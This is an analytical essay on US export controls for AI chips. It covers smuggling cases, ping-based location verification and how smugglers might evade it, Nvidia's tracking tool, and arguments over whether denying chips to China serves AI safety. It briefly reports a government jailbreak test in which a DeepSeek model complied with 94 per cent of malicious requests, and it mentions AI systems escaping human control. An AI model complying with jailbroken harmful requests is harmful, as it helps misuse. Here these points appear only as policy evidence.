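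In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, including an executive and another senior employee, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, as Avellar and Grunewald summarise it, the servers had already left for China by the time of a physical inspection, and the conspirators had replaced them with non-working replicas bearing the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm. These are allegations, but they concern the most thorough check BIS has.

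BIS also carries out too few such checks. CSET's *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026) notes that Bloomberg reported in April on the agency's staff shortages and licensing bottlenecks. The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for the agency in the 2027 fiscal year, which Avellar and Grunewald think would still not be enough. American authorities have sometimes hidden tracking devices in shipments they thought likely to be diverted, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). That may work for a few suspicious shipments, but it would hardly work for every chip Nvidia exports.

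Tracking would not stop every kind of evasion. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* mentions an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei used front companies to obtain more than two million chips from TSMC. A location check in Nvidia's firmware would not have detected those chips.

### Timing a signal

Satellite positioning works for phones, but AI chips need another method, according to ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, a paper with an obvious commercial interest, since GeoComply sells location checks. The usual proposal is the timed, signed reply outlined earlier, known as ping-based or delay-based location verification. Step by step, it works like this:

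1. A registry records each chip's public key and the site where the owner says the chip is.
2. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. Nobody can prepare the reply in advance, because the number is new each time, and no other machine can answer for the chip unless somebody has extracted its key.
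4. The landmark checks the signature, stops the clock and converts the delay into a maximum distance.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after one millisecond, the round trip is at most 200 kilometres, so the chip is at most 100 kilometres away. The earlier figure of 1,500 kilometres for ten milliseconds used the speed of light in a vacuum, which is about 50 percent faster. A cautious verifier would use that speed, because a smuggler might send the signal over a radio link.

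Erich Grunewald, interviewed in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, gives the example of a chip that its buyer has promised to keep in Malaysia. If the chip is in the south of the country, a reply within five milliseconds to a landmark in nearby Singapore would comfortably rule out China. The nearest Chinese province, the island of Hainan, is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take about 20 milliseconds through fibre and at least 13 by any means. The test would be much less useful in Hanoi, which is less than 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, because even a reply within two milliseconds could have come from China. This is why Avellar and Grunewald want many landmarks close to the places where they most expect diversion.

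The errors mostly make a chip look farther away than it is, because the chip needs time to sign its reply and the network may send the signal by an indirect route. These delays cannot make a chip look closer, which is useful for catching smugglers, but honest owners with slow connections will have to answer some false alarms.

With replies to a dozen or more landmarks, the verifier can estimate a chip's position rather than only its maximum distance. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, a brief supporting the bill of that name, puts the median accuracy at about 60 miles. CSET's figure is about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal travels 20 miles (32 kilometres) through fibre and back in about a third of a millisecond, so small network irregularities are enough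 to spoil the estimate. Either level of accuracy is enough to tell most countries apart.

An estimate is also easier to fool than a maximum distance, because it depends on how fast ordinary internet traffic usually travels. A smuggler can send replies by a long detour, or over a private high-speed cable that makes the chip seem closer than it is. The cable cannot carry a signal faster than light, so it does not defeat a cautiously calculated maximum distance, although taking over a landmark would defeat both methods.

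Disconnecting the chip is a much simpler way to evade location checks. Burga argues in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* that a chip that stops replying is itself a warning, because it no longer confirms that it is where it should be. That is true, but chips also stop replying when they break, and some legitimate data centres have no outside connection, so BIS would have to find the smuggled chips among all the others that don't reply. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund suggests periodic on-site audits for data centres without an outside connection.

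Location verification is inexpensive. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that the firmware would cost less than $1 million to develop and the landmarks between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year to run. Fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide, according to research cited in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. Engineers have already demonstrated a rudimentary version on Nvidia's H100.

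*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), a CSET paper Feldgoise wrote with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, is the most thorough comparison with other methods. They found that only pings and physical inspections were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They then simulated more than ten million scenarios with different assumptions, and pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in every one. Feldgoise still wants inspectors to follow up suspicious results, and he says nobody can know how much smuggling the added cost and risk would deter.

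### What a location check misses

A ping works only once a chip is installed and connected, so it cannot locate a chip in a lorry or a warehouse, where much of the diversion could take place. An accuracy of 20 miles is also too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart, so a chip could move from a licensed operator to an unlicensed one across town without changing the result.

Above all, a ping cannot show who is using the chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The landmark would receive the same signed reply in both cases. The article's claim that tracking is not feasible at scale is hard to reconcile with CSET's results, but its point about users is right. A Chinese company that rents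 chips in Singapore can use them without moving them across a border.

### Checking places, users and uses

Avellar and Grunewald therefore propose checking where the chips are (end-location), who has bought or rented them (end-user), and what the computing power is used for (end-use). The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the think tank where Grunewald works, first published their scheme in August 2026. The scheme includes only measures that BIS, exporters or outside auditors could introduce within about a year, though BIS does not yet have a system for accrediting such auditors.

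| Kind of check | Method | Effectiveness, as rated by Avellar and Grunewald | How a cheat might get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-location | Tracing export documents | Low | Forged papers |
| End-location | Inspections on site | High | Replica servers, false credentials |
| End-location | Fixed cameras | Medium | AI-generated video |
| End-location | Video tours directed by an auditor | Medium | Staged rooms, AI-generated video |
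| End-location | Requests to send in randomly chosen chips | High | Replicas, swapped serial numbers |
| End-location | Pings | High | Manipulated delays, compromised landmarks |
| End-user | Thorough background checks on buyers | Medium | Owners hidden behind several companies |
| End-user | Audits of those background checks | Medium | Exporters who leave customers out |
| End-use | Comparing the declared use with the customer's business | Low | A front company in a plausible business |
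| End-use | Audits of the compute that cloud companies supply | Medium | Splitting the work among several companies |

The ratings are based on judgement, not tests. "High" means that even a well-funded, state-linked organisation would find the method difficult to evade. That seems generous to on-site inspections after the Super Micro case. In response to that case, Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check the credentials of the people they meet and confirm that the servers work.

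They intend the methods to be used together. Pings would run all the time, a strange result would lead to a video tour, and a suspicious tour would lead to a visit. They also say that an export agency that only confirms what companies have declared could repeat the mistake of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose early inspections concentrated on particular facilities and missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme.

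The random requests are the most original part. BIS would pick serial numbers from a registry, and each owner would have a day or two to send the chip to a nearby American embassy or consulate, too little time to bring it back from China unnoticed. A single request would expose a shell company that had sent all its chips to China. A real data centre that had sold a tenth of its 2,000 chips would be harder to catch, because BIS would have to request 29 chips to have a 95 per cent chance of picking a missing one. Avellar and Grunewald think the burden would be slight, since data centres replace broken chips anyway. But the study they cite implies about nine replacements a year in a fleet of 2,000, less than a third of those 29 requests. CSET judges that mail-in inspections are not secure enough.

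The end-user checks cover who owns the buyer, who runs it and whether the buyer or any of these people or companies is on an American sanctions list. Exporters already collect some of this information, but Avellar and Grunewald want deeper checks for high-risk sales, with software that searches company records for hidden links. These checks can stop a bad sale but cannot reveal what happens afterwards.

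The audits of cloud companies come closest to what a safety regulator would want, because they add up the operations that each customer has used. But they can miss a customer who uses several providers. Someone who wanted the 10²⁶ operations of the 29-day run could buy a quarter from each of four providers, and each provider would report only 2.5 × 10²⁵. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share information about customers, as banks do to detect fraud.

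### Looser rules for chips that BIS can check

If BIS cannot tell an honest buyer in Malaysia from a smuggler, it has to restrict both. Burga, of the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, argues that this hurts American companies as well as their customers, because broad restrictions push neutral countries towards foreign suppliers and give manufacturers a reason to design American parts out of their products. He proposes basing the limits on how easily BIS can check a chip after export.

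Burga's example is the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. One exception in the rule let a company in a partly restricted country import up to 1,700 H100-class chips a year, worth about $42.5 million, without a licence, and set no limit for the country as a whole. Burga points out that a smuggler can set up a shell company for a few thousand dollars. A smuggler would have needed 59 such companies to collect 100,000 chips in a year. Burga would have cut the allowance to 200 chips in places where he suspected diversion, including Malaysia, Singapore and India, so a smuggler there would have needed 500 companies. Chips with a certified security feature, such as location verification or an operating licence, would have kept the higher allowance.

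This would have tightened the rules for ordinary chips and left them unchanged for certified ones. Burga regards that as an advantage, because if somebody broke the security feature, BIS would be no worse off than before. That advantage would disappear if BIS raised the allowance for certified chips above the old level, which he says it could do. If the feature were then broken, more chips would already be abroad than under the old rules, and BIS could withdraw the certificate but not recover the chips. Burga would not offer this arrangement to China or Russia, since a determined state might defeat any feature.

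The AI Diffusion Rule is gone, but any licensing system could include the same bargain. It also gives buyers a reason to want the feature. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American reseller of Nvidia chips with a base in Malaysia, says his company will adopt Nvidia's tracking tool if it helps customers get approval (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

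### The rule on rented chips

When Avellar and Grunewald finished their research in July 2026, American export rules did not directly cover remote access to chips through the cloud. In November BIS addressed this with the remote-access rule described earlier, which covers data centres that serve Chinese companies. The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees an unusually high risk of diversion.

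BIS issued the rule as an interim final rule, which lets an agency put a rule into force and revise it later. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to the scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. News reports had linked him to a technology executive whose former employer is under US investigation for smuggling chips to China.

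The rule addresses a gap in location checks, but it relies heavily on what exporters know about their customers' customers. A data centre can take on new tenants long after its chips arrive, and pings will not reveal them. To enforce the rule well, BIS will probably need something like the audits of cloud companies that Avellar and Grunewald describe.

Rudometkin supports the aim but worries about "vilifying an entire region". His customers in Malaysia had already passed background checks and now face another layer of compliance. Burga's bargain should help purchasers like them, if BIS ever offers it.

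### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would apply the remote-access rule worldwide and require non-US neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. According to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026), Maggie Eastland and Ian King of Bloomberg saw the announcement as a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

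Fleet Intelligence is free software that lets data-centre operators locate their chips, monitor their condition and check their integrity cryptographically. Operators can use its records to show BIS auditors the identity and location of their chips. Nvidia has also developed a feature that estimates which country a chip is in from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech*, which cites a Reuters report. Nvidia therefore runs the servers and its customers keep the records that BIS audits, and both make money from the chips.

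The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips so far. That is less than a quarter of the number that smugglers may have taken into China in two years, and about half a per cent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's worldwide count, which includes other makers' products. The tool relies on signed statements, which according to Voltgrid News work only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, and not on older chips such as the H100.

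The requirement also applies only to neoclouds outside the United States, so it would not cover a university, a shell company or a reseller that diverts chips before any neocloud has installed them. A neocloud that rented all its chips to a Chinese company could still have perfect location records. Nvidia says it will keep visiting customers' sites after delivery, which may help with diversion but not much with rentals.

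Nvidia gave no starting date, did not list the chips covered, and did not say whether BIS would see the data outside an audit, as Voltgrid News points out. When Reuters asked earlier whether the technology could prevent smuggling, Nvidia would not say, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Nvidia also has not explained what will happen to a neocloud that refuses. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* covers an earlier report suggesting that cloud companies in Southeast Asia would have to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners. Losing that status would be a much milder penalty than losing the supply of chips.

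## Whether denying chips to China is itself a safety measure

Some people who worry about AI catastrophes support the export controls as a safety measure in its own right, because they think the world is safer when Chinese developers have fewer chips, whatever those developers intend to do with them. If they are right, the same policy serves both safety and national security, and it matters much less which goal the designer of a chip feature had in mind.

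People who see denying chips to China as a safety measure give three reasons. First, having fewer developers at the frontier means fewer chances for one of them to cause a disaster. Second, a longer American lead gives American developers time to make their systems safe before anyone catches up. Third, a government that decides who gets chips can attach safety conditions to them, so today's controls could grow into an international agreement. Each reason depends on different facts, so someone could accept one and reject the other two.

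### Fewer developers at the frontier

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare AI chips with uranium. They want governments to know where high-end chips are, to stop smuggling, and to use features such as geolocation to keep count. But they direct these measures mainly at "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. They rely on deterrence to restrain the AI superpowers. If one superpower tried to gain sole dominance through AI, they expect its rivals to sabotage the project with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The paper gives good support for keeping chips from terrorists but much weaker support for denying them to China.

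The argument can still be extended to China. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* puts the number of frontier labs in the United States and China at about two dozen. Suppose, for illustration, that half of them are Chinese and that each lab has a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster, independently of the others. The chance of at least one disaster is then 1 − 0.98²⁴, or 38 per cent. Without the 12 Chinese labs, it falls to 1 − 0.98¹², or 22 per cent. That reduction disappears if a national effort to beat China makes the remaining labs less careful. If each of the 12 American labs has a 4 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one is 39 per cent.

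Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, raises a similar doubt in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He cites a mathematical model of AI races by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues, in which adding teams makes the race more dangerous at low levels of capability and less dangerous at high ones, when each team knows only its own capability. The model shows that having fewer teams does not always make a race safer, but it cannot settle whether denying chips to China would, because nobody knows which of these cases the real world resembles.

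Labs may also differ in how careful they are. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, oppose racing China but point out that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome for everyone. *2028* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, makes a case for excluding Chinese labs in particular. As of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results, and none had disclosed tests of whether their models help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When US government testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models. Chinese labs also often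 publish their models' weights, which lets anybody who downloads them remove the safeguards.

Anthropic competes with these labs, but the gap is too large to dismiss for that reason. However, it is evidence about misuse and doesn't help much in judging whose systems are more likely to escape human control.

A bigger problem for the argument is that the controls have not removed China from the frontier. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI still release models only months behind the American ones. Delaying a lab by a year also delays its risks by a year, but it reduces the eventual number of dangerous developers only if somebody uses that year to make the lab's arrival safer.

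### Who holds the keys

Zilan Qian rejects the label altogether in her post *Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls "AI Safety"*. According to *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, a reply to her, she thinks the label harms the cause of AI safety in China and elsewhere. She describes American researchers who discussed their export-control work with Chinese people, expecting their support. She explains the misunderstanding with the phrase "your butt decides your head", meaning roughly that people's opinions depend on where they sit.

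The reply considers export controls a safety measure but concedes much of this. It describes American researchers as reasoning that everyone wants to reduce the risk of human extinction, that the spread of powerful AI increases the risk, and that export controls limit the spread, so everyone should support export controls. This reasoning overlooks that people can agree that only a few should control powerful AI and still disagree about who those few should be. American researchers tend to assume that it should be the United States, perhaps with other democracies, which the reply admits is far from obvious to a Chinese researcher. The controls create winners and losers even if they make the world safer.

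This concession weakens the argument more than the author allows. If the only concern were how many actors hold the chips, it would be resolved if China kept its chips and the United States gave up its own, which nobody in Washington proposes. Anyone who prefers American holders has to believe that American companies and governments will be more careful than Chinese ones, or will use their power better. That may be true, but it is a political judgement that does not follow from the danger of proliferation.

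The author wants "AI safety" to cover human-rights abuses by people who use AI as well as accidents with the technology. On this definition, denying chips to an authoritarian state is almost automatically a safety measure. But the Chinese government does not share an interest in safety defined this way, and a shared interest was the reason to expect everyone to agree.

The reply also concedes that it is not clear why safety requires holding back Chinese frontier models at all, because current models seem well below a dangerous level. That judgement is hard to maintain after Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected partners in April 2026 and which can, on its own, find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks. The reply's author would rather ban chip sales but let Chinese companies rent plenty of computing power, with some monitoring for dangerous work. This proposal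 is better, because it would keep the chips where inspectors could reach them and would restrict dangerous uses instead of restricting users by nationality. BIS took the opposite approach in its November rule on rented chips.

### What a lead can buy

Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028, and thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it tightened the export controls and stopped Chinese labs from distilling American models, which means training their own models on the answers of more capable American ones. A lead of that size would give democracies "breathing room" to set the rules for frontier AI. In a close race, companies would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

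Rendall and colleagues quote a more specific version of the argument, which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made in 2024. He wanted the United States to build a healthy lead so that it could later "cash in" part of it by spending extra months on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) at the most dangerous moment.

Suppose American labs are 24 months away from a system so capable that losing control of it would be a catastrophe. The table shows, for four hypothetical cases, how much safety work they can do before building it.

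| American lead | What the leader does | Safety work before the first such system | When Chinese labs build one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | Carries on at full speed | 24 months | Month 32 |
| 8 months | Waits 6 months | 30 months | Month 32 |
| 24 months | Carries on at full speed | 24 months | Month 48 |
| 24 months | Waits 18 months | 42 months | Month 48 |

If the leader carries on at full speed, tripling its lead delays the second dangerous system but not the first. There is no extra time for safety work before the first system arrives, and it is just as likely to escape control.

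If the first system turns out to be controllable, an unused lead still has some value, though only for dealing with later systems. The first system's makers would have more time to strengthen defences and work out what had kept it safe, and they could then tell their rivals. As a precedent, Rendall and colleagues note that during the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

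Aschenbrenner's argument depends on more than effective export controls. The leader must slow down when it matters, and the extra months must produce better safety techniques. That is plausible but not certain, since some problems may take more than a year to solve. While the leader waits, China must not catch up by another route or attack the leader's data centres. Whoever ends up ahead must also be fit to hold that much power, and Rendall and colleagues worry that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator at home.

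### How far behind Chinese labs are

In April 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). In May, Anthropic estimated the American lead at several months or more. That summer, CAISI found that Z.AI's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable model with published weights when it came out, but that it too lagged behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026).

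Moonshot's Kimi K3 made the gap look smaller. On its release in July, it tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's text ranking and beat a version of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 that had been at the frontier only weeks earlier, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). But the British and American government institutes found K3 significantly below the most recent frontier models in preliminary tests of its hacking ability (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). A model can evidently match its rivals in ordinary conversation and still trail them at the tasks that most worry safety researchers. OpenAI has since released GPT-6, so none of these comparisons describes the gap in December.

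Eight months is surprisingly little, given the difference in hardware. David Feith, who supports the controls, compares production equivalent to about 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips in 2026 with 62,000 to 160,000 from China's Huawei, or roughly 1 to 2 per cent as many. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts Huawei at 4 per cent of Nvidia's total computing power this year and 2 per cent next year. It also cites a study's estimate that, with tighter controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

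If the compute behind notable models doubles every six months, as it did on average after 2010, an elevenfold difference equals a gap of about 21 months. An eight-month gap equals only a two-and-a-half-fold difference. This conversion is crude, because national totals are not the same as the compute behind one model. Still, Chinese labs seem to be doing much better than their domestic chip supply would suggest.

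Anthropic's explanation is that Chinese labs get round the restrictions by smuggling chips, renting computing power abroad and distilling American models. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) puts more weight on better algorithms and model designs. It accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' compute, but doubts that they can stop the companies from building advanced AI. Closing the loopholes should lengthen the American lead if Chinese labs depend on them, but may not if the labs have learned to make better use of limited compute.

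Kimi K3 could have been a good test, but both sides can cite it until somebody establishes how Moonshot built it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had obtained servers with Nvidia's banned GB300 chips and used more of these chips in Thailand, probably for training. He also accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale (ChinaTechNews.com, *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). Researchers replied that the distillation claim lacked evidence, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, 2026).

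The best recent evidence that the controls matter comes from Chinese companies. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but expects to take 12 months or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). How much ground Moonshot would lose depends on how much each model improves on the last. If each release brings the same improvement as before, the company will progress at half its old speed and fall another six months behind each year. If each release improves enough to make up for the longer wait, the company will keep its old pace, but its newest model will be six months old on average instead of three.

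These are forecasts, and the November rule is only weeks old. Some of the delay so far has another cause. Z.AI planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November, but American companies' safeguards against distillation have helped to hold it up. Those safeguards protect models and require no special chip features. The new limits on computing could now push the release into 2027. Meanwhile, Z.AI has released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters, and claims that a new design lets it match models three or four times its size. If that claim is true, it supports Chatham House's point.

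Anthropic replies that better algorithms don't replace compute. Finding them takes experiments that require chips, and AI models now do some of the research, so a lead in chips should grow into a lead in algorithms. This argument is reasonable, but it implies only that Chinese labs will find improvements more slowly.

Ding is more concerned about the long run, because the controls may encourage China to build its own advanced chips and supply chains, beyond the reach of any future restriction. He thinks this drawback offsets more of the controls' benefit if AI takes a decade or longer to change the balance of power, as electricity did. Anthropic sees little evidence that Chinese chipmakers are catching up, and the production figures support that view for now. Some effects of AI are also arriving faster than Ding's comparison with electricity suggests. With access to Mythos Preview, the makers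 of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

The controls have probably slowed Chinese labs by months so far, and the November rule may slow them further. This is enough to support the first part of the lead argument.

### Safety or speed

The release of Mythos Preview is also the best example of a developer using its lead for safety. Because no rival had released anything comparable, Anthropic could give the model to selected partners first so they could repair their software. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built it first, the Chinese government would have had first access. Ding sees some validity in this, but doubts that Chinese law clearly requires labs to hand over such discoveries. However, Anthropic held back the release of a finished model, while Aschenbrenner's argument requires the leader to hold back development too.

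Nothing in Anthropic's paper commits the company or the country to using a lead for safety. In the favourable scenario for 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead "and the lead is growing", whereas using the lead for safety would shrink it. The lead is meant to give time for writing rules and norms. The paper's recommendations concern chips, distillation and exports of American AI, and none sets a point at which American labs should stop or wait. Anthropic also wants democracies to adopt AI faster. All this would benefit its business, which is a reason to ask for a firmer promise, though it does not make the argument wrong.

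The American government has shown even less interest in slowing down. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration has said it intends to achieve "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern for whether a superintelligent system would be properly aligned. In early 2025, when the administration sought to dismiss probationary staff, it targeted most of the federal employees who worked on AI, including AI safety. In September 2026, Trump played down calls for a slowdown. Some of the government's safety work continues, including CAISI's tests of AI models, but these tests do not delay the development of new models.

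A further difficulty, which talk of "the American lead" tends to hide, is that the United States has several competing AI developers. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, a small number of labs lead the field and all of them are American. Each would still have competitors close behind it, and no export control would change that. If one of them paused for 18 months to work on safety, another American lab would overtake it long before a Chinese one did. To use a national lead for safety work, the American labs would have to agree to pause, or Congress would have to make them.

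The lead argument justifies export controls combined with a binding plan to slow down, but the United States currently has only the export controls. Without the plan, denying chips to China can delay some misuse and give defenders a head start, but it does not make the first dangerous system any safer.

Denying chips to China could make matters worse if the effort to stay ahead also speeds up the leader. In the imaginary cases above, an American push that brought the dangerous system forward by six months would leave 18 months for safety work instead of 24. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to divert money from safety research, increase secrecy and make cooperation harder. They also doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence yet, and quote the AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated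 actors". Anthropic points to the tens of billions of dollars that Beijing has put into AI and chips. Both could be right, since a government can want a leading AI industry without aiming for superintelligence. In that case, American efforts to get there first might push China into racing too.

A very long lead gives engineers time to work on safety, but it may also give China a reason to act before time runs out. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that states will sabotage a rival that seems about to gain a monopoly on power, and a 24-month lead that kept growing would look that way to China. Rendall and colleagues add that much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, where an AI race could help turn a crisis into a war.

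### From an embargo to an agreement

The remaining argument is that the controls are a foundation to build on. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes four institutions that build on one another. Governments would first regulate large training runs at home, starting with risk assessments. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would align the national rules and monitor compliance. A Secure Chips Agreement would deny the most advanced chips to countries that did not comply. Finally, the United States and its allies would carry out frontier training runs in a joint public-private project.

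Belfield bases the Secure Chips Agreement on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to states that do not comply with IAEA safeguards. He thinks chips may be easier to control. The goods on the nuclear export lists have 6 to 59 manufacturers each, while many steps in chipmaking have only 1 to 3. Chips also go out of date quickly, so a country cannot stockpile enough to stay at the frontier for long.

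He lays out the agreement in four phases:

1. A registry records every advanced chip and its owners.
2. Each company that handles a chip is responsible for it until the next one takes over, and auditors make random checks.
3. New chips must have security features, which could include location verification, limits on networking and remote shut-off.
4. Member states withhold advanced chips from any country that does not follow the agency's safety rules.

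All of the safety conditions come in the fourth phase. The first three would improve any embargo, whatever its purpose, so a government that stopped after the third would have a very effective way to keep chips from China but no safety agreement. FlexHEG's designers, who hope export controls will pay for treaty technology, face the same problem.

Belfield acknowledges that the agreement would encourage smuggling, create an unequal division between countries and add to the tension with China, which he expects to stay outside the agency at first. On the tension with China, he argues that the existing controls shut the country out completely, whereas the agreement would offer a way back in. BIS now licenses some H200 sales, but without safety conditions, so China still cannot earn access by being careful. Part of the first step in Belfield's plan is also gone, because he wanted domestic regulation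 to grow from a reporting requirement that Washington has since revoked.

Supporters of the controls also see bargaining from strength as a route to an agreement. China is more likely to accept a limit if the alternative is a race it is losing, and negotiators normally give up an advantage as part of a treaty, not before it. Anthropic believes useful talks on safety are most likely when the American lead is large. Chris McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* argues that only a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure through export controls can change Beijing's calculations.

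The best reply to this comes from alesziegler, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, who argues that China is unlikely to accept permanent inferiority in AI, for much the same reasons that the United States would refuse it. A pause would therefore probably have to set the same ceiling for both countries. If China were behind, the United States would have to wait for it to catch up or cut back its own capabilities, and it would have to give up more if its lead were larger. Successful chip controls would thus make China more willing to agree to a deal but the United States less willing. The writer tentatively suggests that this may be why nuclear arms treaties came only after the Soviet Union had more or less caught up.

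The bargaining argument would be more convincing if Washington had said what it wanted in return for easing the controls, because a threat works as leverage only if the other side can end it by agreeing to something.

It is harder to say whether the controls have already damaged cooperation on safety. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* blames competition between the US and China for slow progress towards an international safety framework. Xiao (2026), in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, fears that a preoccupation with rivalry will make the two countries lose one of the few areas where they can still work together. A commentary from CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes retaliation on both sides. For example, after China's vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Claude, the Chinese company Alibaba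 banned its staff from using the model.

On the other hand, both governments have agreed to restart their dialogue on AI while the controls are in force. *Export Controls Are AI Safety* adds that some exchanges on companies' safety frameworks have also succeeded in this period, partly because the organisations that talk to Chinese labs are usually not the ones that work on export controls. Its author thinks containment with slightly hampered engagement is better than either alone. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) looks for ways to work with China without spreading the technology. The controls have clearly not made cooperation impossible, though nobody can observe how much more there would have been without them.

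Denying chips to China may do the most harm to hardware-enabled governance itself. Ding expects tighter chip controls to undermine cooperation, especially if on-chip checks become a useful way to govern AI. A treaty would require China to let foreigners verify what its data centres compute. If Chinese officials know these checks mainly as a way to catch Chinese buyers, they have good reason to refuse.

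## The charge that safety arguments legitimise American dominance

Besides objecting to foreigners checking their data centres, Chinese officials see the chip controls as an attempt to hold their country back. Some scholars and analysts outside the Chinese government agree, and add that people worried about AI safety gave this attempt a respectable excuse. Their argument, the hegemony critique, combines four claims: that safety researchers supplied the reasoning behind the American controls, that talk of existential danger let Washington take exceptional measures, that the resulting rules keep other countries dependent on rented American services, and that whoever can monitor or stop a chip abroad has power over its owner. These claims need separate tests, because the last could be true even if the first were false.

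### China's complaint

China's formal case began on 12 December 2022, two months after the first controls, when it requested consultations at the World Trade Organization (WTO), the opening step of a trade dispute. According to USTR, the American government's trade office, the request covered advanced chips, supercomputer and chipmaking items, and related services. Kanth (2022) quotes Beijing's arguments in *China initiates dispute at WTO over US sanctions in CHIPS Act*. The title is misleading, since the CHIPS Act is a separate law that subsidises chipmaking. China accused the United States of overstretching "national security" to cover protectionism. It also objected to the foreign direct product rule, through which Washington regulates goods made abroad with American technology, because the rule imposes an American policy on other WTO members.

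Washington maintains that the WTO cannot review questions of national security, and USTR repeated this even in a procedural letter about Taiwan's request to join the talks. WTO panels disagree. That same December, one ruled that the American steel and aluminium tariffs of 2018 did not qualify for the security exception, because the United States had not imposed them during a war or other emergency in international relations. Washington rejected the ruling. It could do so with few consequences because it had blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body, leaving nobody to hear a final appeal.

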